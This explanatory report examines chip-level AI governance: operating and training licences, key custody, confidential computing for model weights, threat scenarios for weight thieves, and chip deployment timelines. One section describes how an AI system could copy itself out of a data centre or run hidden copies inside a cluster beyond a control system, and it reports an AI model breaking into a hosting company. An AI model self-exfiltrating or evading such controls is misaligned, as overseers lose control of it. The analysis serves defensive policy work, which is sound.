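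Nobody has built a full system whose cost could be measured, so Petrie and Aarne set targets instead. They guess that data-centre operators would ordinarily accept a cost increase of 1–2%, or 5% if regulations required it. Without special circuits, encrypting everything on an H100's fastest links would take about 3% of its computing power. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip, and technicians ideally shouldn't open it for repairs. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but it is far from being a processor that can enforce rules on a frontier run.

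The fourth approach limits which chips may exchange data at high speed. One version, which O'Gara and colleagues call a "fixed set", lets the manufacturer or installer authorise a pod of chips to communicate freely with each other but only slowly with other chips. Under an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the identity of its partners and accepts only as many as a regulator has permitted. The fixed set is simpler, but it makes replacing a broken chip awkward. With the adjustable cap, attackers can also target the message that raises the limit.

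Encryption could limit which chips can work together. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the developer first declares which chips will send data to which. Each chip's guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority and receives a certificate and the public keys of the approved partners. It uses these to share a temporary decryption key with only those partners, so chips that aren't on the list can't read the data. A training licence for 50,000 chips would list the 50,000 chips that may work together, and the developer could keep using its other chips in small groups to serve users. Of the four designs, this one fits a training licence best. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks already protect the links among 72 GPUs, which provides part of the necessary technology but doesn't give a regulator control over the limit.

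A link limit works better when pods are smaller. Ansari describes a proposal to hold traffic outside a pod below 1 gigabyte per second, while an H100's fastest links carry 900. Suppose several pods jointly train a model with a trillion weights, and after each step they have to exchange a two-byte correction for every weight, or 2 terabytes in all. In a pod of 1,000 chips, each chip has to send 2 gigabytes, which takes two seconds, a modest delay if the step itself takes ten seconds or more. In a pod of 72 chips, each has to send 28 gigabytes, which takes about half a minute and slows the run severely. Ansari found no published analysis of where to set such limits.

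New training methods reduce the traffic further. Ansari, who rates link limits on chips as speculative, reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. O'Gara and colleagues say an attacker might need to compromise only a few devices to carry the combined corrections between pods. Defeating operating licences, by contrast, would require tampering with every chip.

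### Who holds the signing keys

Two private keys control a licensed chip. The regulator's key signs licences, and the chipmaker's key signs firmware. In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware contains the public key that the chip uses to check licences. Anyone who can sign firmware, whether Nvidia or a thief with Nvidia's key, could therefore replace that public key or remove the licensing function. The security blocks avoid this problem by fixing the regulator's public key in the circuit, but then nobody can change it if the regulator's private key is stolen. Petrie's partial solution is to use a different key for each batch of chips.

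A chipmaker could run the licensing service most easily, since it already sends its customers firmware. But it earns its money from the companies it would have to refuse, and in Google's case it would be licensing itself. A government agency such as CAISI would have less commercial interest in the outcome, but it answers to the president. The third possibility is to share the power by having several parties sign each licence.

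Petrie suggests requiring signatures from a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds. The choice of fraction affects two dangers in opposite ways. Suppose there are five signers:

| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys a thief must steal to issue licences | Signers who must refuse to cause a halt | Signers who can be offline without causing a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
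| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against unauthorised licences, but it lets any one signer shut the chips down, by accident or on purpose. If one signature is enough, no government can cause a halt alone, but a single stolen key unlocks everything. Three of five is a reasonable compromise for ordinary renewals, but halting the chips in an emergency would require three signers to agree that the danger was real. Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs and lists how to handle an unresponsive signer among the open questions.

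Petrie and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which developers would commit their own chips to a rule, such as a limit on training compute, for a fixed time and could not withdraw early. Each would agree only if its rivals did, and no authority could decide to stop a particular company. This could support a voluntary agreement among American companies, but it would not constrain a developer that refused to join.

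### What could go wrong

Officials could hurt a company just by delaying the renewal of its operating licence. They might do so because they disliked how its chatbot answered political questions, or because it had turned down a government contract. The Commerce Department's action against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 makes this a realistic worry. Petrie and colleagues point out that a rule applied equally to every chip is harder to abuse than a licence for a named device. They also acknowledge that whoever sets the rules can very easily gain great power over how people use the chips.

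CNAS argues that governments could put the features into chips now and leave them unused until they are needed. That would save years in a crisis, but it would also give a later administration controls that it never had to persuade Congress to build.

A technical failure could do as much damage as an abusive official. If 50,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, stopping them for a day costs $2.4 million in rental value, and customers' losses may be much larger. If every AI chip needed a licence, most of the stopped chips would probably belong to companies that train no frontier models. Someone who destroyed every copy of the regulator's key would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, although each backup would also need guarding. Criminals who broke into the signing service might try to extort a ransom from the whole industry.

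Licensing would probably favour the largest companies. Petrie expects little trouble for chip owners because most AI chips belong to big firms that can handle the paperwork. But a start-up that rents its chips has fewer lawyers and less money to survive a delay. An official who would be afraid to halt Google might let a newcomer's application wait for months. Established developers would also have a reason to lobby for strict conditions that they already met.

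Licence applications and renewals would reveal much about a company's plans. Even without seeing any code, the regulator would learn how many chips a developer was using for a run, when the run started and how long it lasted. That information would be valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much information and too much power to restrict chips could overreach. CNAS replies that the hardware needs no secret monitoring or back doors, because the user can choose which facts to prove. In a compulsory scheme, however, a developer that declined to prove the required facts would lose its licence.

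Allied governments would also object that if the United States held the only keys, it could stop Nvidia chips in a data centre in Frankfurt or Tokyo by letting their licences expire, perhaps during a trade dispute. Ansari expects many states to find such leverage unacceptable, and considers this objection more serious than the technical ones. Rules about location raise the same problem, because a chip can prove roughly where it is by exchanging messages with a trusted server, and whoever runs the server can disable the chip by refusing to answer.

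The United States could give each ally a key for the chips on its own territory. This would protect the ally's independence, but an American developer might then move a forbidden run to whichever country was most willing to approve it. If approval instead required signatures from three of five governments, neither the United States nor Germany could decide alone whether a German data centre kept running. The United States would also lose the power to halt a run in Texas on its own, unless American chips had separate rules.

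### Safeguards and their effect on speed

Limiting the licences to large clusters would remove most of the danger to ordinary businesses. Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset", a set of uses that no authority can revoke. Small clusters could always run, provided their outside links were too slow for them to join a bigger one. Programs that the authorities had approved as safe, including popular AI models, could also always run. Most chips that serve users would then need no licence. The authorities could still halt a large training run just as quickly, but a finished model would be harder to stop, because one copy needs few chips and could keep running within the baseline. If the authorities approved a model and later discovered that it was dangerous, they couldn't withdraw it. Petrie and Aarne also warn that security faults in such a baseline would be impossible to patch without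 the users' cooperation.

Open designs have no effect on speed. If the chipmaker publishes the licensing circuit and its firmware, outside engineers can look for hidden functions and check randomly chosen chips against the published design. This would be especially valuable to allied governments, which have no reason to take Nvidia's or Washington's word for what the hardware does. The flexHEG design also separates the part that destroys a chip after tampering from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger the destruction remotely.

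If a court had to approve a halt first, the chips would keep receiving licences while it decided. The law could instead require the signing service to renew every licence automatically unless the regulator had ordered a halt in writing, with a prompt hearing afterwards. The company would then have a decision to appeal, and an official could not punish it by ignoring its application. The regulator could write the order in minutes. The company would bear the losses from a mistaken halt until the hearing, so the statute might also offer compensation.

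The hardest choice is what the chips should do when they can't reach the regulator. A grace period protects customers if a server fails, but it delays a halt by the same length of time, and an owner could disconnect the chips to gain the extra days. Dropping immediately to the baseline or to 1% of normal speed avoids that delay and lets some work continue, though at 1% a busy commercial service would effectively be down.

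The regulator can set different allowances for different chips. A training run that stops can usually resume from its last saved weights and lose little except time, whereas a hospital or a bank may need its AI service back within minutes. If the link permissions identify which chips belong to an approved frontier run, the regulator could give those chips allowances of one day and any others that need a licence allowances of several weeks. A three-day failure of the signing service would then interrupt a handful of frontier training runs without affecting anyone else's work.

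## Protecting model weights and limiting the use of stolen copies

A training licence doesn't constrain someone who steals finished weights, because a thief doesn't need to train anything. Chip-level controls can make weights harder to steal from a Western developer, and they might also make a stolen copy harder to use. The developer has an incentive to make the theft protections work on its own chips, but limits on use would have to work on chips run by the thief, who would want to defeat them.

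### Decrypting weights only inside approved chips

Developers can easily encrypt weights on a disk or on their way across a network. But a chip can compute only with readable numbers, so anyone who controls the server can wait until it decrypts the weights and copy them then. Confidential computing closes this gap by decrypting them only in memory that the server's administrator cannot read. A developer could set it up like this:

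1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate, heavily guarded key server.
2. Before a machine loads the model, it sends the key server an attestation of its chips' identity, their firmware and the program they are about to run.
3. The key server compares the attestation with a list of approved chips, firmware versions and programs.
4. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only that protected program can read.
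5. The chips decrypt the weights in protected memory, answer users' requests, and erase the key when they stop.

A technician who steals the disk then has only encrypted data. The developer can also block a machine, or a firmware version with a known fault, by removing it from the approved list.

Confidential computing hardware protects any program on the approved list, including one that somebody has altered to write the weights to a file. Anthropic's design paper on confidential computing for AI services therefore covers the procedure for loading a model and the environment in which engineers build the protected software, as well as the service that answers users. Guards and locked doors still matter, because a skilled attacker with physical access may be able to defeat the chip.

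A frontier model is spread over many chips, so the links between them also need protection. The link encryption that could limit cluster size can protect them too, if chips share keys only with partners that have passed the same checks. A device attached to a cable would then record nothing useful. The H100 has special circuits for encrypting its connection to the server's main processor, but O'Gara and colleagues expected the faster links between GPUs to need such circuits too. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks now protect those links.

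One such rack can hold a very large model, so a developer could serve users without readable weights ever leaving it. Training is harder to protect because the weights are spread over many racks, the software saves copies at regular intervals, and researchers keep changing the code. Someone has to review each new version of the code before the key server can approve it, and researchers in a hurry will resent the wait.

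### RAND's advice and what developers have deployed

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of leading intelligence services, and level 5 the few top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Much of the advice has little to do with chips. Developers should keep copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored machines, let staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and pay outside experts to attack the defences. Level 4 adds confidential computing and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. At level 5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network except when a public service is using them. RAND considered level 5 impossible in 2024, and the necessary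 measures could take five years to deploy, according to SecurityWeek.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production at the time. They disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

The case for limiting outgoing data rests on the size of the weights file. A server with a 10-gigabit connection could send out 2 terabytes of weights in under half an hour. If hardware limited total outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, the same transfer would take 23 days, while users could still receive roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second. But a service that produces video would need a much higher limit, and a thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights.

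Developers' public documents describe their plans in more detail than the protection they have in place. In May 2024 OpenAI called for AI chips that would keep weights encrypted until they reached an authorised GPU. A year later, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights and a rule that two people must authorise access. It did not claim that these measures would stop a state that specifically targeted it. Its paper on confidential computing sets out design principles but does not show that all its models run on systems built to them.

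Mixed hardware makes full coverage harder. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, points out that Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's own chips across three clouds, and that the weights are only as safe as the weakest of these. The newsletter also reported that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Google's attestation of TPUs does not by itself keep weights encrypted in use.

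None of these protections requires a regulator to hold a key to anyone's chips. The developer decides which machines may decrypt its weights, and the features are already on sale. A regulator could require a certain security level and send auditors to test it. That may well be necessary, because a developer whose weights are stolen bears only part of the harm if the thief uses them to attack others.

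### Getting a chip to refuse a stolen model

An operating licence does not identify the model being run, so a licensed chip would run a stolen model as well as any other. To block stolen models, the chip would need permissions tied to particular weights.

Under such a scheme, the chip would have to find the weights among everything else in its memory, compute their fingerprint, and check for a signed permission specific to both that fingerprint and that chip. A signature on the weights alone wouldn't help, because a thief could copy it along with the file. If the chip ran only models with permission, it would also block altered copies of the stolen weights, since those would have no permission either.

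But everyone else who uses the chips would need permissions too. A hospital that fine-tuned a downloaded model would have to get the new version approved before using it. Weights change every few seconds during training, so the chip would also need a reliable way to distinguish training from use. A general-purpose AI chip would become more like a games console, which runs only titles its maker has signed. Companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI would bear most of this burden.

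A list of forbidden models would not affect those companies, but thieves could easily evade it. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint changes completely if a single number in the file changes, and rounding the weights changes nearly every number. Many different sets of weights also give exactly the same answers, so a thief can disguise a model without damaging it.

The chip could check for close resemblance instead of an exact match. It would then need some description of the stolen weights to compare against, which the developer would hesitate to put on millions of chips. Each chip also holds only a fragment of the model. Resemblance wouldn't prove theft either, since thousands of legitimate models are derived from the same few freely available ones. And if the thief distilled the stolen model into a smaller one, the new weights might not resemble the originals closely enough for the check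 to work.

Investigators can identify a stolen model more easily when they can query the service suspected of running it. They can ask questions to which the stolen model gives unusual answers, and use the results in court. But they must find the service first, and further training may change the answers.

The best way to make stolen model weights useless is to encrypt them before anyone steals them. A thief who takes the encrypted file still needs a key, which the developer's server won't release to unapproved chips, whether they come from Nvidia or Huawei. This protection is permanently lost once an unencrypted copy leaks.

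### How few chips a stolen model needs

The memory calculation is short. A model with a trillion parameters, or weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up

10^12 weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes = 2 terabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the model. In practice, the thief would want a few more, perhaps four standard servers with eight GPUs each, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing.

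Newer chips have more memory, with 141 gigabytes on the H200 and 192 on the B200 according to a comparison by the GitHub user the-dsvolk, so 15 H200s or 11 B200s would be enough. The thief can also store each weight less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. At 4 bits per weight, the model shrinks to half a terabyte and fits on three B200s. A rack of 72 such chips, which Nvidia advertises for models of this size, could hold six copies at the full 16 bits.

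If the 25 H100s average 40% of their peak speed, which is generous for this kind of work, they perform about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. At that rate, they would need more than 300 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and the law does not count running a model as training it anyway. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them costs $50 an hour, or about $440,000 a year, compared with roughly $140 million for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

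A regulator watching for large clusters will therefore not notice a stolen model running on 25 chips. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 25 chips would also cover university laboratories and small companies. The thief's chips might also fall within Petrie and colleagues' baseline ruleset, which no authority could revoke.

A thief's supply of chips still limits what they can do with stolen weights. Twenty-five chips could run a team of hacking agents but could not serve millions of customers. A thief who wants to compete with the developer, or to run thousands of agents at once, needs far more hardware, which makes them easier to find.

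### What the controls do against each thief

The middle column of the table assumes that the developer keeps every copy of its weights under confidential computing. The last column assumes that Western chips need operating licences but cannot recognise particular models.

| Thief | Getting a readable copy | Running it |
|---|---|---|
| State with its own chips | Slowed | Missed |
| State-linked firm renting Western chips abroad | Slowed | Large-scale use slowed; small-scale use mostly missed |
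| Criminal group | Mostly stopped | Slowed slightly |
| Insider with access to a Western cluster | Stopped for most staff; slowed for those who control keys or approved software | Missed inside the cluster |
| AI system copying itself | Stopped unless it controls keys or approved software | Slowed slightly outside the cluster |

#### A state with its own chips

An intelligence service can combine software flaws that nobody else knows about with recruited employees and tampered equipment. RAND notes that Chinese law requires people to report newly found flaws to the state before they tell the affected company. Encryption removes the easiest routes to the weights, so the service has to attack the key server, the approved software or the chips, which may take years longer or fail.

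If model weights are stolen, Western chip controls are irrelevant to how the copy is used. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that China's output of AI chips would reach only 1–2% of American production in 2026. That shortage holds back the training of new models, but it hardly affects a military hacking unit that needs a few dozen chips, although its engineers would have to adapt the stolen model to Chinese hardware.

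Chinese companies have also copied American models' capabilities without getting the weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six of them of training their own models on answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). CyberScoop names the six as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and reports that the campaigns have been under way since 2024 and involved millions of exchanges. The agencies described this copying as the core of the companies' development strategy. In April a White House official, Michael Kratsios, had said that such copying let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal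 AI secrets* (2026).

Encrypting the weights does not stop someone from copying a model using only its answers. The developer has to find the accounts responsible and close them. Knowledge of how to build a model can leak even more easily. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of the most valuable methods can be passed on in a brief conversation.

#### A state-linked firm renting Western chips abroad

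For years, a Chinese company could avoid the limits on chip sales by renting the same chips in a third country. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Sellers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that an overseas data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is based in one of those countries. It applies even when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres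 that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. At 16 bits, an H100 has about 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

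That threshold is a strict barrier to training. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But they could hold 30 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The department says it wants to keep Chinese companies from using rented chips for "training or running" advanced models, yet a firm could run one stolen model while staying far below the threshold. The threshold covers a single data centre or several linked ones, so the firm might also rent smaller numbers of chips from unconnected providers.

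The rule requires sellers and data centres to check whether their customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners, but a well-built front company may conceal them. Chips can also go missing. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have ended up in China.

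Governed chips would help mainly after investigators had found the stolen model. The regulator could then stop renewing the licences of the chips running it, even if the provider refused to cooperate. Until then, the firm running the model could use the chips like any other paying customer. Confidential computing could even help the firm by preventing the provider from looking inside the machine and finding the stolen weights.

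The November rule also formally abolished an export control on weights that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The government never enforced it. Thieves would have been unlikely to apply for a licence, but the control could have given the government a say in which foreign data centres American developers sent their weights to.

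#### A criminal group

Some criminals are very capable, though they rarely have an intelligence service's patience. RAND cites Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers and got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung largely by tricking people into giving up their access. Confidential computing works well against this kind of attack because a stolen password might let the group into a server, but it would not make the server's memory readable or let an unapproved machine obtain keys from the key server.

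The two leaks that RAND mentions both involved models that developers had shared with outsiders. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after the company gave copies to outside researchers, and a Mistral model leaked in January 2024 through a customer with early access. Developers could avoid such leaks by letting partners run a model on protected chips without receiving a readable file.

A group with a readable copy of the weights could rent chips under a false name, and identity checks by cloud providers would be the main obstacle. Operating licences would disable chips stolen from a warehouse, but rented chips in a commercial data centre would have valid licences. If the group published the weights instead, anyone with enough hardware could run them, and shutting down one copy would achieve little.

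#### An insider with access to a Western cluster

Confidential computing prevents most employees from stealing a model's weights, because they can use the model without being able to read them. The remaining risk comes mainly from the few people who can change the approved software, the list of approved machines or the rules for releasing keys. If two of them must agree to any change, a thief in the group has to recruit or deceive a colleague.

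An insider could misuse a model without stealing its weights. An engineer could run it on the developer's own cluster without its usual safeguards, perhaps to plan a cyberattack. The chips would be genuine and licensed and the weights would be the right ones, but the hardware cannot detect what the model is being used for. The developer would have to rely on job logs, limits on who may start a job, and monitoring of the model's outputs.

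#### An AI system copying itself

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026), an openly available Chinese model helped contain the breach.

To copy itself, a model would have to obtain its own weights in readable form, move perhaps 2 terabytes out of the data centre unnoticed, and find about two dozen well-connected chips to run on. A model that only receives and returns text has no direct access to the file holding its weights. Confidential computing would keep that file unreadable even if the model took over an ordinary server, and a limit on outgoing data would give staff days or weeks to notice the transfer.

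These barriers are weaker against an AI agent that works as one of the developer's engineers. If it can change the approved software or the key server's rules, it has the same opportunities as the most trusted human insiders and works much faster. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring people to approve such changes on separate machines that no agent can control. The agent might also start an extra copy of itself inside the cluster, where the hardware would again detect nothing wrong. OpenAI's Control Room could halt that copy if it ran as a registered research job, but not if the agent ran it outside the system.

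Outside the cluster, the copy would need money and a false identity to rent chips, much as a criminal group would. If investigators traced it to a data centre with governed chips, they could ask the provider to shut it down at once. If the provider refused, they could have the regulator withhold the chips' next licences. By then, the copy might have copied itself to chips that need no licence.

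## Which chips the regime would reach, and when

Chip-level controls bind a developer only if it has to use chips that have them. It might instead train on older chips, defeat the controls, or move the training run beyond the regulator's reach. How easily it could avoid the controls depends first on how soon chips that have them replace the ones now in use.

### How long the chips would take

CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari cites the same research for another four years of deployment. If leading chip firms started now, governed chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

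How long the controls would take to arrive depends on how much security the regulator wants. CNAS proposes starting with firmware updates, then moving to chips that permanently show signs of tampering, and finally to chips that fully resist it. The forecasting post *can hardware save us from software* gives rough times for similar stages, counted from early 2026.

| Option | Time needed | Works on existing chips? | Security |
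|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Months to develop, then installation | Yes | Weak against physical attack |
| Tamper-evident parts added to existing servers | 3–8 years to wide use | Yes | Adequate if inspectors can visit |
| New tamper-proof chips | 6–12 years to wide use | No | Meant to withstand a state |

The two longer estimates are of what is feasible rather than likely, and they assume ample funding and willing chipmakers. The post adds about a year if companies wait for a policy before starting work.

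Firmware updates suit domestic enforcement better than export control. A smuggler with H100s will not install an update that can disable them. A developer in California could also refuse, but the regulator has a list of the developer's chips and can check the firmware on each one through attestation. A failed attestation or an outdated firmware version is evidence of a violation. This method does not work on chips too old to support attestation, or against anyone able to attack the hardware itself.

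### The clock on the other side

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines sharply in November 2026. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

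The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%, and they have not settled on an explanation for the error. But several simpler extrapolations also produce dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

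If these forecasts are right, no newly designed chip will be in use when the first such systems appear. Even on CNAS's most optimistic figure, one would not be ready until mid-2028. Firmware updates, backed by inspectors, are the only chip-level controls that could arrive in time. If the systems appear five years later than forecast, tamper-evident parts could be widespread by then and tamper-proof chips might be starting to appear.

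Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause would give chipmakers more time and create a rule that someone would have to enforce for years. Hardware that comes too late for the models of 2027 might therefore still help enforce a later limit. AI could also speed up chip design, but replacing millions of chips would still depend on factories and on owners willing to pay for the new ones.

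### What the old chips could still do

Suppose that from a certain date every new chip is governed, and that no old chip is retired or updated. The ungoverned share then falls as the total grows:

| Yearly growth in installed compute | Ungoverned after 2 years | Ungoverned after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 20% |
| 100% (doubling) | 25% | 6% |
| 200% (tripling) | 11% | 1% |

The regime would be less complete than these percentages suggest, because the old chips all still exist. The chip designers in Voronoi's comparison shipped computing power equal to about 4.5 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025. Even without growth, shipments would have added the equivalent of 18 million H100s during 2026. A developer that used one million of these at an average of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each would reach 10^26 FLOP in just under three days.

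To ensure that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 100 days on ungoverned chips, the regulator would have to leave each developer with access to fewer than about 29,000 ungoverned H100s. That is roughly one for every 600 shipped in 2026, on the assumption above. Growth in the number of new chips would not achieve this, so the regulator has to deal with the old ones.

Old chips matter less if the rule applies to the frontier rather than to a fixed threshold. If the largest training runs keep growing at their past rate, they will be a hundred times larger in a little over three years. One million H100s would take 289 days to complete a run of 10^28 FLOP, and by then a competitor with newer chips would be far ahead. Better algorithms partly offset this by letting a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which keeps its old chips useful for longer.

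A regulator could order firmware updates for old chips, add tamper-evident parts to their servers, replace them at the largest sites, or scrap them. Scrapping working chips would be extremely expensive. According to *can hardware save us from software*, replacing the capacity of the major data centres would take perhaps three to five years, and adding parts might take two to four if the work went smoothly. A ban on producing chips without the controls would cost less, but existing chips would remain usable until they wore out.

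Ownership is concentrated enough that a regulator could cover most of the old stock by dealing with five companies. It would also have to record every resale, because companies sell their old accelerators as they replace them, and a developer could collect the used ones through intermediaries. But 29,000 H100s running together draw about 20 megawatts, and a developer would have trouble explaining that much electricity use at a site it had not declared.

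### When the developer designs the chip

A regime that left out Google's TPUs would have a very large gap, but if it covered them, Google would build the mechanism used to enforce the rules on its own training. The same would be true of any other developer that trained on its own accelerators.

Product rules normally apply when a company sells or exports something, but a TPU that goes from the foundry to Google's data centre in Iowa has no outside buyer. A domestic mandate would therefore have to cover whoever operates the chip as well as whoever sells it.

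Google has the skill to build an enforcement mechanism. CNAS notes that Google already uses on-chip functions to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But those functions guard against intruders, and the regulator would need a mechanism that guards against tampering by Google itself.

The firmware on an accelerator could count every operation during a certification test and miss some afterwards. A certifier that only tested sample chips in a laboratory might not notice. Volkswagen cheated diesel emissions tests in a similar way. Its engine software recognised an official test and reduced pollution while the test lasted, and its cars passed for years until researchers measured the exhaust on the road with portable equipment.

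Independent certification would begin with a public standard for what the mechanism must do and which attacks it must withstand. CNAS proposes that NIST, the US standards agency, write technical standards and publish reference designs. The certifier would then need the full circuit design and the firmware source code, because a hidden function elsewhere on the chip could bypass a working meter. Ansari points to open designs for the security processor, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which any outsider can study. Google helped found OpenTitan, so it should have little trouble using that design. The certifier's staff would still have to examine the rest of the TPU, which is secret, under strict confidentiality.

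The certifier would also have to confirm that the chips in the data centre match the design it approved. It could take chips at random from the production line and from working servers, cut some open, and compare the circuits with the drawings. Ansari cites a proposed scale for AI audits whose top level includes destructive tests of this kind. The scale's designers consider that level not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

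Google would keep changing TPU firmware after it was approved. To prevent secret changes to the count, TPUs could be designed to run only versions signed by both Google and the certifier. This would delay updates, including security fixes. When Google found a security flaw, the certifier would have to review the fix within hours or leave the flaw open to attackers.

The certifier should not depend on the developer for its income, and it should keep looking for faults after the chip is in use. CNAS recommends government programmes that pay hackers for the faults they find, and suggests starting with a public prize for breaking the security features of today's AI chips. Finding qualified reviewers may be the hardest part, since many of the people who understand modern accelerators work for the companies that make them.

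Until such a system exists, a regulator at Google's sites could rely on equipment that Google did not design. A power meter on the building and resident inspectors with access to the job logs would provide some of the same assurance, much as portable emissions-testing equipment did for Volkswagen's cars.

### Tampering by the owner

Ansari divides attackers into three levels. Commercial companies that want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties would mostly attack the chip's logic. They might alter firmware where the start-up check is weak, disguise their workloads, or exploit a mistake in the licence check. Well-funded groups outside government, in countries that tolerate them, could also attack the hardware. They could measure small changes in a chip's power use to extract a secret key, or disturb its voltage at the right moment so that it accepts an invalid licence. States have laboratories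 that can open a chip and rewire its circuits with an ion beam.

Petrie's security blocks have about 40,000 transistors each. Ansari considers this a tight limit once designers add protection against power measurement and voltage attacks. Smartcards and payment terminals need both protections, and their makers have found that these use space, power and design effort.

Rewiring chips one at a time is impractical on a large scale, even for a state. If a skilled technician needed four hours per chip, altering 50,000 chips would take about 100 technicians a year, and any of them could report the company. Ansari therefore thinks perfect tamper resistance is unnecessary. The defences need to make cheating more expensive than obeying for companies and private groups, and to ensure that tampering by states leaves traces for inspectors to find, as the International Atomic Energy Agency tries to do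 for nuclear material.

A frontier developer has a budget closer to a state's than an ordinary company's, so it could afford a laboratory for tampering with chips. But it would still be legally required to let inspectors in, so chips that reveal tampering are probably enough, even if they cannot prevent it. A broken seal, a chip that no longer authenticates with its original key, or a batch of supposedly scrapped chips that the company cannot produce would each give the regulator grounds for an investigation. CNAS also considers tamper-evident chips potentially sufficient where inspectors can periodically examine the hardware.

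Inspectors have to check the chips for tampering before the damage is done. A 29-day training run could begin and end between two annual inspections, so inspectors would have to arrive at random and at short notice, and check a sample of chips on each visit. A broken seal will not deter a developer's managers if they expect to be beyond punishment once the run is finished. In that case, the regulator would want chips that resist tampering, which are the furthest from being available.

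For domestic enforcement, a firmware flaw is a more serious danger than physical attack, because one exploit may work on every chip of the same model and leave no mark on the hardware. Evidence of the exploit would have to come from other records, such as a signed count of operations that is too low for the electricity the site used. Ansari similarly worries that states could plant a weakness during design, packaging or manufacture and so affect an entire production run. A developer that designs its own chips could plant one without infiltrating a supplier.

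### One run at many sites

A developer could split a large training run across data centres too small to attract attention. If it spread 100,000 H100s over 20 sites, the 5,000 chips at each site would draw about 3.5 megawatts, compared with 70 megawatts for a single cluster.

Commercial fibre lines could connect the sites. In INTELLECT-1, a project Ansari cites, machines in different places exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Suppose a model with a trillion weights followed the same schedule and each site sent two bytes per weight. Each site would have to transmit 2 terabytes every 38 minutes, or about 7 gigabits per second, which a commercial fibre line can carry. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the frontier. If they can, Ansari thinks large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

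If every chip were governed, a domestic regulator could detect a training run even if the developer split it across sites to hide it. Each chip would count its operations wherever it was, so the developer's total would still include the run. Limits on cluster size would miss it because no site would exceed them, and cloud records would reveal it only if the regulator combined them.

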